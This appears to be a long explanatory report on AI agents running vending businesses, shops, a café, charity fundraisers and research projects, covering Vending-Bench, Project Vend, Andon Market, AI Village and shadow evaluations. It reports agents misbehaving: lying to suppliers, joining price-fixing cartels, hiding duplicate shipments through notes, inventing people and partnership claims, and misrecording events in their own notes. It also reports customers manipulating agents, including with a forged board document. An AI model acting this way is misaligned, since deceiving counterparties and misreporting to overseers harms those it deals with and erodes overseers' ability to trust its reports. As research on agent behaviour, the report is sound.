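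Some cases are harder to judge because asking for a discount is ordinary bargaining, and many people would tolerate some bluffing, especially towards suppliers who may be dishonest themselves. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. By that standard, Claude Opus 5.5 lied when it told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about a fifth less than it really had. In another run, the model's supplier refused it a discount, but it told a new supplier that it was paying the discounted price, and the new supplier matched it.

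Models with the same goal set different limits on their conduct. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, but it lied to suppliers and refused refunds. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers, kept goods that nobody had charged it for, and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes, so it could continue the practice after the original decision had left its context. GPT-6 Astra never lied, according to Andon Labs, and earned the most.

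Astra's result shows that an agent can get a high score without lying, but it doesn't rule out that lying would have earned more. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than the models before it and earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) then reported that the next model, Claude Fable 5, behaved worse and found ways to rationalise what it did. These models differ in skill as well as conduct, so comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of honesty on earnings. Running one model with and without a rule against deception would give a better estimate.

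The agents may also have treated the simulation as a game in which nobody gets hurt. But Opus 5.5 turned down cartels in the same kind of game, so the setting alone doesn't explain why Opus 5 joined them. TechRepublic cautions that the simulation doesn't prove Opus 5 would act this way in a live business.

An owner could add rules to the prompt, starting with a ban on price-fixing. That ban would have stopped Opus 5's cartels, but not Grok 4.7's hidden shipments or Opus 5.5's invented price history. The owner would also have to say how the agent should treat suppliers and customers in situations the rules don't cover, and how much profit it should give up to treat them that way.

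## Project Vend, a real shop run by a model

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs gave an agent a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office to see how it would manage with real customers. Customers in the simulated vending business buy according to a formula, while real ones ask for odd things, argue about prices and sometimes try to fool the seller.

### The shop and its instructions

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which lasted about a month. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a shop made up of a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Its prompt described it as the owner of a vending machine, with the task of making a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. It had a starting balance and would go bankrupt if that fell below zero. It could also sell products other than snacks and drinks.

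The agent could search the web, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context. Andon Labs' employees restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and answered questions for free. The agent was not told that its emails to wholesalers went to Andon Labs, which supplied the goods.

The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but it was much worse at refusing bad deals.

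### Metal cubes and Irn-Bru

One employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Others then ordered cubes, and the agent began selling what it called "specialty metal items". When another employee suggested taking pre-orders, it announced a "Custom Concierge" service. The agent kept selling snacks, so these changes added to its strategy instead of replacing it, although Anthropic calls them pivots. Both were reasonable responses to what customers wanted, and pre-orders show demand before the shop spends any money.

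The agent then quoted prices for the cubes without finding out what they cost. The shop's net worth fell most steeply when the agent bought a lot of cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

These losses were evidence that the agent should change its prices rather than stop selling cubes. In the second phase, another agent made a profit on some types of tungsten cube, which became easier once Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could add logos itself. Dropping the cubes after the first losses would have been premature, because a smaller change, checking the cost before quoting a price, could have fixed the problem.

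The agent also passed up a profitable offer. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the United States, and the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. The sale would have made $85 before delivery costs. The agent already had a buyer and a price, so it only needed to look up the cost, not explore further. Checking costs would have led it to accept this offer and to raise its prices for the cubes.

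The model didn't always respond to direct criticism. A customer pointed out that it was selling Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge that had the same drink for free, but the model changed nothing. It raised a price because of high demand only once, when it increased the price of a citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95.

### Announcing an end to discounts

Customers persuaded the agent to issue many discount codes, and it let other customers use them to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. One employee questioned its 25 per cent discount for Anthropic staff, which was close to a general price cut because staff made up about 99 per cent of its customers. If the agent bought an item for $2 and priced it at $3, the discount would reduce its profit from $1 to 25 cents.

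The agent told the employee that this was an excellent point. After more discussion, it announced a plan to simplify its prices and eliminate discount codes. Anthropic reports that the agent was offering the codes again within days.

The agent had recognised the problem and chosen a sensible remedy. Announcing the plan took one message and pleased the person who had complained, but carrying it out meant refusing every later customer who asked for a discount. Each refusal would disappoint someone, while any single discount cost little.

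Anthropic doesn't establish whether the agent forgot its plan or remembered it and gave in. It calls memory a substantial problem and also suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. If the agent forgot, the scaffold could show it the pricing policy before every reply. If it gave in, the scaffold could stop it from issuing discount codes at all. Either way, anyone counting pivots should check what an agent does afterwards, since Oota and colleagues' agents also often failed to follow plans that were in their prompts.

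An agent can also threaten to change course for a bad reason. On 31 March 2025, Claudius made up a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee corrected this, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it claimed to be a person and said it would deliver orders wearing a blue blazer. It later returned to normal, and Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode.

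### Seven machines and a $1 truck

By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines at AI companies and related firms. According to its *Safety Report* (2025), the agents running them had used six models, served more than 500 people and sold over $14,000 of goods. None had made a meaningful profit, even though the company's staff regularly intervened.

In the report's most expensive example, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 held a "Happy Hour" and sold everything for $1, including $50 credits for future purchases. A customer bought 1,000 of these credits, worth $50,000, for $1,000. The agent then let him pay the $1,000 with the credits, so he spent no money of his own and had almost $49,000 in credit left. Another customer asked for a Tesla Cybertruck, and the agent added one to the order for $1.

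A customer had asked the agent to include "trust" and "business" scores in every message, and the agent gave the buyer of the credits 10 out of 10 for both. Andon Labs thought the agent was paying far more attention to these scores than to profit. The scores were a proxy measure that the agent could raise just by writing a higher number.

The sale ended after someone asked whether the agent could afford it. The agent estimated that the goods would cost about $493,345, compared with $40 in revenue, asked Andon Labs for guidance, and then cancelled the orders. It could have worked out the cost earlier but did so only when asked. Andon Labs reports more generally that reminding an agent of its profit goal helps it resist customers' requests. The company also sent its agents a daily message asking them to reflect on their goals and actions, but this evidently wasn't enough to stop them from favouring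 customers over profit.

Andon Labs also required a person to approve purchases. This stopped an order for $5 MacBooks, which customers had negotiated by copying an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile. Without such interventions, the agents would have lost more money than the shops actually did.

### New tools and a manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published that December, covers the second phase. Anthropic replaced the original model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic and Andon Labs also changed much of the scaffold:

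| Change | What Anthropic reports |
|---|---|
| Required checks of price and delivery time before a quote | Higher prices and longer waits; among the most effective changes |
| Inventory records that always show what each item cost | Meant to prevent sales at a loss; no separate result |
| Links for collecting payment before ordering | Meant to reduce the risk of customers not paying; no separate result |
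| A manager agent | About 80 per cent fewer discounts and half as many giveaways, but three times as many refunds and twice as much use of store credit |
| A separate agent for clothing and custom goods | Decent profits on many products |
| Stronger prompts | Fewer unwise discounts |

Weeks with a negative profit margin became rare, although the shop still couldn't reliably make money on its most popular items.

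The manager, called Seymour Cash, set targets such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. It said that it had to approve all financial decisions and that every price needed a margin of at least 50 per cent. In one message, it praised Claudius for $408.75 in revenue and set a target of $15,000 for the quarter, roughly the total sales of Andon Labs' seven machines by late August. Revenue is a proxy for profit, but it can rise while profit falls, as the cube sales had shown.

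The manager rejected more than 100 of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers, but it approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89 per cent of the total. The increase in refunds and credits also suggests that these replaced some of the discounts, and they can cost more. If an item costs the shop $6 and sells for $10, a 20 per cent discount still leaves $2 of profit, but a full refund leaves a $6 loss if the customer keeps the item. Anthropic reports the number of discounts and refunds but not their value, so the net effect on profit is unclear. Anthropic suggests that the business may have become profitable in spite of the manager.

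The manager ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. The two sometimes messaged each other all night, drifting from sales into "eternal transcendence". Andon Labs had seen a milder case of this in August, when an agent estimated that gym passes could bring in over $500 a month "with zero risk" and its manager agreed enthusiastically without questioning the figure. The pairs of agents in the investment experiments may have reinforced each other similarly. Anthropic had more success with the merchandise agent and attributes this partly to a clear division of work.

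### Better judgment or fewer choices

The improvement could have come from better models, better information or rules that prevented the worst decisions. Anthropic made many of these changes together and adjusted the system throughout. Its employees had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, so the number of discounts might have fallen somewhat anyway.

The required checks probably account for much of the gain. The agent still set its own prices, but it had to look up the cost before quoting a price, which directly addressed the mistake behind the cube losses. Requiring the manager's approval was a weaker rule because it only passed the choice to another copy of the same model.

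The agents did badly in situations their procedures didn't cover. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to accept until another employee told them a 1958 US law bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to employ anyone. It also announced that an employee had been elected chief executive, based on an unchecked claim about the votes.

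The evidence therefore points more to procedures than to better judgment, although the newer models may also have contributed by using the tools better. Running the old model with the new tools, and the new model with the old ones, would help separate the two effects. A checklist based on earlier mistakes is least useful when an agent has to change strategy, because the agent may never have tried the new one.

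Wall Street Journal reporters tested both the original and the later set-up. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that they talked the agent into giving away its entire stock. They also used a forged board document to persuade the manager agent to give up its authority over prices. Requiring a manager's approval offers little protection if customers can convince the agents that the manager has lost that authority.

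The results kept improving when customers were less hostile. *Andon Labs lance Pion*, a French article about the company's platform for running businesses with agents, reports that leading models ran the office machine profitably by late 2025.

### A shop with rent and wages

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco managed by a Claude agent called Luna. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports a $100,000 budget, two human employees and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Luna chose the stock, set prices and interviewed staff. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's site written 13 days in, Luna claims to make dozens of decisions a day, most of them without people. It asks "the Board" when it lacks a tool or is uncertain about strategy, so people may have influenced the strategic decisions, which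 matter most here.

After five months, the budget was down to a little over $60,000. *KI-Agentin Luna* (etailment, 2026) reports revenue of about $20,000 and AI costs of about the same amount. Over 150 days, that revenue averages about $133 a day, while the rent alone is about $250 a day. Luna had estimated that it needed about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

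The shop probably lost more than the fall in its budget. If it took in $20,000 and its balance fell by $40,000, it spent about $60,000. Five months' rent and the AI bill come to $57,500, which would leave only $2,500 for stock, decoration and two full-time employees' wages. Andon Labs is presumably paying some of these costs separately.

Luna's choices contributed to the weak sales. It ordered too many kinds of scented candle and priced a $25 book at $48. A reporter quoted by Slashdot found an empty shop with a hodgepodge of gifts and few snacks. Luna should compare products by how much each would earn above its own cost, leaving out the rent, which is due whatever the shop sells. A different range might reduce the losses without making the shop profitable, which would still be worthwhile.

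The clearest record of Luna changing course concerns an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna wrote an attendance policy after the shop opened but then forgot it, according to Stan (2026) in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for existing rules and consider whether the employee was suitable. IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts* reports that Luna first recommended a formal warning, and recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs asked it to think harder about the employee's suitability. People then reviewed the decision and carried it out.

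Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson concluded that a human manager would have acted much sooner. But a warning was a reasonable first step, particularly if Luna hadn't given one before. When an employer asks a question again, it can suggest that the first answer was wrong, so the dismissal shows little about what Luna would have decided alone. Luna's failure to apply its own policy is better evidence, and it resembles Claudius's return to discounts. The problem continued with a newer model. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes a day in July when an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late and Luna, then running on Claude Fable 5, recorded "no issue".

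### A café and fifteen online businesses

Andon Labs also gave an agent called Mona a café in Stockholm. The agent advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers (Fortune, 2026). After about two weeks, PYMNTS ran the headline *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), but *Andon Labs lance Pion* reports that both the café and the San Francisco shop initially lost money because of rent and wages, so early sales were a poor proxy for profit. The article also mentions improvement with newer models but gives no figures.

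These agents knew what kind of business to run, but in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google come up with their own business ideas and try to make a profit from real customers. The 15 businesses listed in late 2026 had made 12 sales in total, and each had lost between $18 and $503. The one with the smallest loss, Exhibit Volume, had sold nothing, while Santa Picked Up had made four sales and lost $177. At this stage, ranking the businesses by profit favours those that have spent least, so it can't show which ideas are more promising.

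### Customers who talk back

Real customers gave Claudius information that a demand formula could not. A joke showed that customers would buy metal cubes, and complaints pointed out problems with the discount policy and the overpriced Coke. Customers could also use these conversations to manipulate Claudius, so it had to judge which requests were useful and which were attempts to trick it. On most days, people at each site tried several times to fool Andon Labs' machines. The company accepts that this makes the tests less realistic, and an ordinary shop would probably face fewer such attempts.

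Researchers can't rerun a month in a real shop under the same conditions. They can't, for example, repeat the $100 offer for Irn-Bru to the first Claudius with only the prompt changed. The second phase wasn't a repeat of the first either, because the models, the tools and the customers' behaviour had all changed. A single run also can't show whether a bad result came from a poor strategy or bad luck. Simulations can be repeated, but they only cover situations their designers thought to include.

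Andon Labs recovered some of that ability by replaying the dismissal scenario with seven models. Replaying a real decision lets researchers compare what different agents would do with the same evidence, but it can't show how the employee would have responded to an earlier warning, or whether the shop would have earned more as a result.

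## AI Village, the same charity fundraiser in 2025 and 2026

AI Village is a long-running public experiment by AI Digest, a project that tracks what AI systems can do. Its organisers came close to repeating a field trial when they gave two teams of agents the same goal a year apart. In April 2025, they asked four agents to choose a charity together and raise as much money as they could, and the agents raised about $2,000. In April 2026, a team of much more capable models raised $510.

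### How the Village works

Each agent has its own computer, a Google account and access to the open web, and all the agents share a group chat. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that after every 40 actions, such as clicks or chat messages, the scaffold prompts the agent to write down what it wants to remember before it starts a fresh session. Agents sometimes lose important facts this way. For example, an agent that leaves its Twitter account out of its notes may never post there again.

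The organisers usually send a goal, followed by one to four messages a week. In the 2025 fundraiser, viewers could also write in the chat. They sent agents on errands, helped them when they were stuck and sometimes played tricks on them. The organisers closed the chat to viewers later that year.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 2 April to 9 May | 2 to 24 April |
| Running time | 66 hours | 93 hours |
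| Models | Claude 3.7 Sonnet throughout; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1, later replaced by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3 | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro; Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 joined late |
| Human involvement | Viewers helped and distracted agents in the chat | Agents-only chat; organisers restricted outreach; a few viewers gave advice elsewhere |
| Charity | Helen Keller International, then also Malaria Consortium | Doctors Without Borders (MSF) |
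| Main strategies | Twitter, a press release, forum posts | Websites, posts on platforms for AI agents, videos, games |
| Money raised | $1,984 | $510 from 17 donors |

The running times come from the timeline on AI Digest's website, which also summarizes each run. Claude models wrote the summaries, and AI Digest warns that they may contain mistakes.

The organisers give the 2025 total as either $1,984 or a rounded $2,000, made up of $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for Malaria Consortium. The 2026 figures differ by $5. The main donation page, *AI Village Turns 1* (claude.opus.46.model, 2026), shows $505, and the other $5 probably came through MSF's own donation system, which the agents also used.

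### What the first team tried

The 2025 team chose Helen Keller International on its first day, after looking at estimates from GiveWell, which compares charities by how much good a donation does. AI Digest reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cited a cost of $3,500 per life saved through vitamin A supplements. The agents themselves interpreted the goal as picking the most cost-effective charity, which it didn't require. They later added Malaria Consortium for donors in the European Union who couldn't give to a US charity, and it received a quarter of the money.

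In *Season 1 Recap*, Tekofsky calls Claude 3.7 Sonnet clearly the most effective agent. It set up the first donation page, ran a Twitter account, answered questions from the public and sent a press release. Its most successful posts were part of a parody in which mosquito executives panicked about donations to prevent malaria.

The agents divided the other platforms among themselves. o1 took Reddit and planned to build a reputation by commenting first and posting appeals later, but Reddit suspended it as a bot before it posted one. The plan was reasonable, but it delayed the appeals, so the team still didn't know whether Reddit users would donate.

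The team tracked its donations, which measured its success directly, but the agents often spent much of their time on Google documents, progress trackers and reports until the organisers urged them to do something else. Writing documents is an appealing kind of progress because an agent can finish one by itself, whereas a donation depends on someone else.

People also had to correct more basic mistakes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided to thank donors by email, since thanks tend to bring further donations, but it had no address, so it made one up. A person had to explain that the address didn't exist and that debugging wouldn't help.

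Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one problem without such help. After the agents repeatedly failed to share files through Google Drive, it sent its teammates a banner image through another service, LimeWire. The failure that prompted this local revision was much easier to detect than a failed week of tweets would be, because the other agents either could open a file or couldn't.

### A well-known charity and a ban on cold outreach

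In their opening message in 2026, the organisers recommended choosing a charity that was "widely known and recognizable". *We are 5 AI Agents who built a 29-page Charity Website*, a post by Gemini 3.1 Pro, reports that the agents chose MSF unanimously (gemini-3-1-pro). The advice suited a goal stated in dollars, because a famous name probably makes fundraising easier.

MSF was less suited to one of the team's first audiences, the Effective Altruism Forum, whose users care about how much good each dollar does. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) posted an appeal there, claiming that MSF was among the most effective uses of donations "according to EA-aligned analysis", but gave no figures. A user warned in a reply that the agents' comments might be spam and that the agents hadn't explained why MSF was relevant to the forum. The first team's choice, which had an estimate from GiveWell, would have been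 easier to defend there.

About a week into the campaign, the organisers told the agents not to contact people who hadn't invited it, or post on websites that hadn't shown any interest in hearing from them. They made this rule because of the agents' earlier behaviour. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that Claude agents had tried to send about 300 emails during earlier goals, most of them containing invented claims about partnerships or users. During a week of "acts of kindness", agents had also sent some people unwanted thank-you emails. Binksmith adds that the agents often overestimated how useful recipients would find their messages, or didn't consider it at all.

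Gemini 3.1 Pro called the result a "major pivot" in *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026). It cancelled its plans for IndieHackers, a site for people starting businesses. The team turned to sites that accepted AI agents, such as ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents, and kept posting on X and DEV, a site for programmers.

The agents were still posting appeals, but most of their new readers were AIs with no money of their own. An appeal on ClawPrint could raise money only if a person happened to see it or an AI passed it on to its user. A viewer called Minuteandone suggested that the agents explicitly ask other agents to tell their humans to donate.

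The idea had some chance of working. One message on the donation page came jointly from another instance of Claude Opus 4.6 and its user, Evan, who had met the Village agents during an earlier goal. Another donor had previously helped Gemini verify its account on Moltbook, a social network for agents. But both had already had some contact with the agents, unlike someone who had only read one of thousands of similar comments.

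Under the ban, the agents could still answer people who had contacted them, improve their own pages, or ask permission to approach someone. On 14 April, the organisers introduced a tool for requesting permission, but a bug lost the first day's requests. In *$320 Raised for MSF!* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026), Gemini reported that the team was still waiting for answers about several platforms.

### 187,270 comments

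The agents directed most of their promotion during the fundraiser at other AIs, and the ban doesn't fully explain why. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, notes that they had just spent a week talking to agents outside the Village and carried on in the same way.

Claude Opus took this furthest. On ClawPrint, which had 37 writers and 3,366 posts, Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments, an average of about 56 per post. If it wrote them all within the campaign's 93 hours, it produced about one every two seconds, so it was almost certainly using a script.

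Even if every donor had come from ClawPrint, the campaign would have gained only one donor for every 11,000 comments. Opus could have learned as much from a few hundred comments. It could also have used a separate donation link on the site to track which gifts came from there, and stopped if none did. Commenting took Opus little effort, which may have given it little reason to check. A person writing each comment by hand would have asked much sooner whether it was worth the effort.

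Claude Opus 4.6 later described the problem, writing that the "path of least resistance is to keep posting", as quoted in Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Kozobarich, an outside observer of the Village, argues that agents with open-ended goals have no reliable sign that they are done, so they make up their own signs, which are often wrong. The same agents may therefore do far too much of one thing and stop too early on another.

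The team also worked hard to prove that the campaign was honest. It adopted the motto "Verify the rails, not the custodians", meaning that donors should check the payment links instead of trusting the agents, and published its totals in a format that other programs could read. Kozobarich observes that the agents put more effort into this than into reaching potential donors. Proof of honesty helps only with people who are already considering a gift, and the agents had little evidence that distrust was keeping donations low.

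GPT-5.4 repeatedly searched the Village's history to see what was going on. Tekofsky compares this to refreshing a mailbox to avoid getting new work. Kimi K2.6 arrived in the last days, sent many messages to agent forums and then waited.

The habit also appeared outside fundraising, in a later project where Claude Opus 4.5 had a goal measured in subscribers but kept reporting views. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) reports that the model noticed the substitution only on a day set aside for reflection. It then answered six neglected messages from people in one afternoon.

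### The wrong benchmark

The 2026 team also misjudged how well it was doing. It believed the first team had raised only $232, a figure it had found on one agent's page. On 10 April, with $235 from six donors, it announced in *FINAL COUNTDOWN* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026) that it had beaten the previous year's total. It then set a new target of $250, although its donation page had a goal of $5,000.

An organiser corrected the figure on 14 April. Gemini edited another post, *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026), to give the true total of $1,984. The organisers had published this total long before, so the agents could have checked it before announcing a record.

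The mistake mattered because the agents used the benchmark to judge their strategy. A campaign with $235 looks like a success that needs a final push when compared with $232, but it has raised only 12 per cent of the actual previous total of $1,984, so it probably needs a different approach. The goal was to raise as much as possible, so neither figure was a reason to stop. But an agent whose goal has no set end point tends to treat a benchmark as one, and this team's benchmark was less than an eighth of the correct figure.

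After the correction, an organiser urged the agents to do something more creative than posting links. They made two YouTube videos, a quiz, a memory game, guides to employer donation matching, and a poem that readers could unlock once the campaign reached $500. In *New YouTube Video* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026), Gemini offered free code reviews in exchange for donations.

The viewer Minuteandone helped with much of this. They told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which GPT-5.4 had assumed was impossible, and suggested making a game. They also pointed out that a page for generating thank-you letters misled donors, because the letters didn't come from the agents. AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026) praises the agents for moving from spam on agent platforms to work for human readers, and for fixing faults within minutes.

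The change didn't clearly bring in more money. The team raised about $300 in the 12 days before the correction and another $210 in the 11 days after it, a fall from about $25 a day to $19. The new work may still have helped if donations would otherwise have stopped. But so few people gave that one generous donor could reverse the comparison. Nearly a third of the money, $160 of the $510 total, came in as the number of donors rose from 14 to 17.

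### Why the totals don't rank the models

It would be easy to conclude that the older models were better fundraisers, but Tekofsky rejects this. The main reason for the lower total, in her account, is that fewer people were excited to follow the second campaign, and viewers had been the main source of donations in the first. She gives two causes:

- The chat was now for agents only, so viewers could no longer talk to the agents or help them out.
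- AI agents had become a normal part of many people's work, so a fundraiser run by them was less of a novelty.

The messages on the donation page support the idea that people gave partly out of affection for the agents. One donor wrote, "You guys are precious!!", and another congratulated them on their anniversary. Only two of the five displayed messages praised the charity or the cause, and both also praised the experiment. If most donors gave because they enjoyed watching the agents, closing the chat before the campaign began removed one of the team's best ways to raise money.

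The 2026 team also faced the ban on unsolicited outreach. The 2025 team could send press releases and post on any site that allowed it, and had people in the chat to correct its mistakes. But the 2026 team had about 40 per cent more running time, so a shortage of hours doesn't explain its lower total. It also built things the earlier models would have struggled to finish, including a 29-page campaign site.

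These differences could outweigh a large improvement in the models, but they don't excuse every choice the second team made. With a smaller audience, the team had more reason to look after the people still watching, and the comments on ClawPrint did little for them.

### A week of self-chosen goals

Between the two fundraisers, from 8 to 12 December 2025, the organisers let each agent choose any new goal and suggested that the agents clear out their email inboxes as a side task. DeepSeek-V3.2 built a dashboard of activity in the Village, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote to people about AI consciousness. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 took up the inbox task and built elaborate systems for tracking their contacts.

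Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro began the week by listing what they believed were faults in their computers. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) describes an "Atlas of Friction", with entries such as "The Toast Blockade" and "The Dock Trap". On the second day, Binksmith told the agents that unexpected behaviour nearly always came from their own mistaken inputs. He added that the two Gemini models were especially likely to mistake their own errors for computer faults.

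One of them, apparently Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepted this at once. It called further documentation a waste of time and wrote, "I must pivot immediately." It then spent two and a half days trying to receive a single file from another agent. It tried email, shared links and download tools before a teammate sent the file through the chat in 24 pieces. This time it kept changing its method, but it never seems to have evaluated whether the file was worth half the week.

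Gemini 3 Pro was slower to agree. Kozobarich and Horwitz report in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* that it asked a human volunteer to reproduce the faults. When the volunteer couldn't, it accepted that the errors were its own. In its notes, however, it wrote that it had disproved the faults by careful testing, and it left out Binksmith's message.

### Noticing failure without help

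The agents already had plenty of evidence that their computers worked. During a debate tournament in September, Binksmith had repeatedly told them to stop documenting bugs, and the agents had found that 48 per cent of the bugs they reported couldn't be reproduced. The Gemini models were still documenting bugs three months later.

More failures couldn't have changed their minds, because either a clumsy agent or a faulty computer could explain a misplaced click. Telling the two explanations apart takes a test whose result depends on which is right, such as having someone else perform the same action. Gemini 3 Pro's request to the volunteer was such a test, but the agent made it only after an organiser had challenged its belief. Asking another agent would have been less reliable, because some had begun to doubt their own computers after reading Gemini's reports.

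A lack of donations is just as ambiguous. It could mean that the team hasn't posted enough, that people distrust AI fundraisers, or that the appeals aren't reaching anyone with money. The 2026 team mostly acted on the first two explanations by writing more comments and producing more proof of its honesty. It could have tested the third by asking a few viewers how they had come across the campaign.

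Gemini 2.5 Pro's quick change of course shows that it could drop a strategy once someone told it what was wrong, but not that it could judge whether the correction was right. Binksmith was right in this case, but an agent that simply defers to organisers would have dropped a good strategy just as quickly. Agents in the Village don't always defer, however. Kozobarich describes a group that imagined a document, searched for it for a day, and then treated the organisers' statement that it didn't exist as an attempt to deceive them.

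The correction didn't last either. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* (July 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" about an intelligent enemy inside the system. This time the organisers asked the other agents to help it. Tekofsky suspects that Gemini's notes contributed to this belief, because an agent that has recorded many faults expects its next misclick to be another fault. The Village has only one Gemini 2.5 Pro, so she can't tell whether a copy with fresh notes would do the same.

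During the 2026 fundraiser, Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed on its own that agents on the AI platforms were repeating themselves, and it listed the threads to avoid. This was better judgment than Opus showed on ClawPrint. When Gemini later shortened its notes, it replaced this reason with a warning that the threads could cause "context collapse within the simulation". It kept avoiding them, but its notes no longer included the real reason, which it would have needed to recognise the same waste of time on another site.

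## Research agents given unpublished research questions

The fundraising agents in AI Village had to infer from a lack of donations that something was wrong, but a research agent can get more direct feedback by sending its draft to a reviewer. In mid-2026, two agents writing research papers did this repeatedly, and their own AI reviewers recommended rejection all 14 times. Each agent kept revising the same paper.

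In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether current models can do research that has no fixed target. They gave each of two agents the central question of a paper that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but was not yet public. That paper's human authors then graded the agent's paper. One agent scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

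### How a shadow evaluation works

Kirgis and colleagues call this method a shadow evaluation, because the agent works on the same question as the original study without seeing that study. They wanted to avoid the drawbacks of the two usual tests. A verifiable task gives an exact score, but whoever set the task has already decided what to measure. Blind peer review can handle an open question, but reviewers often disagree, and a developer can submit many papers and report only the accepted ones.

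In a shadow evaluation, an unpublished paper's authors write its research question without hinting at a promising approach, and they help set the budget. The agent can't look up the answer or have learned it in training. The authors have spent months on the question, so they can tell real progress from apparent progress. But each test needs an unpublished paper, willing authors and days of expert reading, and this study covers only two questions.

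The first question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas of language models, meaning stable patterns of behaviour such as formality or caution. The researchers wanted to know whether a developer could measure, control and combine these traits by changing a model's parameters. An existing method, activation steering, alters the model's internal signals while it runs, without changing its parameters. The agent had to produce a method, evidence on whether the traits were independent, and at least one test on behaviour it hadn't trained directly.

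The second question came from a team that included Viet Nguyen at the University of Toronto. It concerned TabPFN and similar models, which read a table of labelled examples and predict the labels of new rows without further training. For example, a hospital could use one to predict which patients will return, but the model might become less accurate without warning when patients start arriving from a different clinic. The agent had to design a detector that raises an alarm when accuracy has dropped and ignores harmless changes in the data, without seeing the correct labels for the new rows. The detector also had to depend on something specific to this kind of model.

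### Budgets, rules and human help

Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, the agent system from the first section. Each had $3,000 for model use, its own computer, web access, and credit for renting graphics processors to run AI experiments. They could check their spending and remaining time at any point and delegate work to subagents. One subagent saw only the finished PDF and reviewed it as a conference referee would, and three outside AI tools provided further reviews.

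In two pilot runs, the agents settled on an approach too quickly. Kirgis and colleagues therefore told the new agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, but let them start sooner if a subagent judged that they had explored enough.

People intervened three times but did not help with the research itself. They patched a fault in OpenClaw that kept crashing sessions. They extended the 120-hour deadline by 24 hours because the agents had submitted papers that the agents' own reviewers still rated as weak rejections, along with lists of what they would do with more time. They also asked for a rewrite because the prose was hard to follow. The agents did the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments on rented processors, which impressed the human authors.

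### The personas run

The personas agent planned to compare three methods and had about 42 hours for exploration. It stopped after five hours, having quickly tested the first method, seen some positive results and dropped the other two. A critic subagent approved the exploration at the first request.

Stopping after five hours isn't necessarily a mistake, because an agent can do in five hours what might take a person days. The agent may have underestimated its own speed when it made the plan. Leaving two of the three methods unexamined with 115 hours left is harder to defend.

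The agent set out to show that training a trait would also change untrained behaviour. An early test found no such effect, and the agent dropped the claim within the first ten hours. It then used much more computing power to confirm the negative result, repeating it on Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and on Llama 3.

The paper scored 3 out of 10 in its first self-review, and the agent ran the stronger experiments the reviewer had asked for. One compared the agent's method with a rival steering method under an identical training budget. With capacity matched, changing the parameters worked no better than steering, which overturned the paper's main claim. This would have been a good time to return to the two methods the agent had set aside, but it kept the paper and declared it finished, apparently with about seven hours left.

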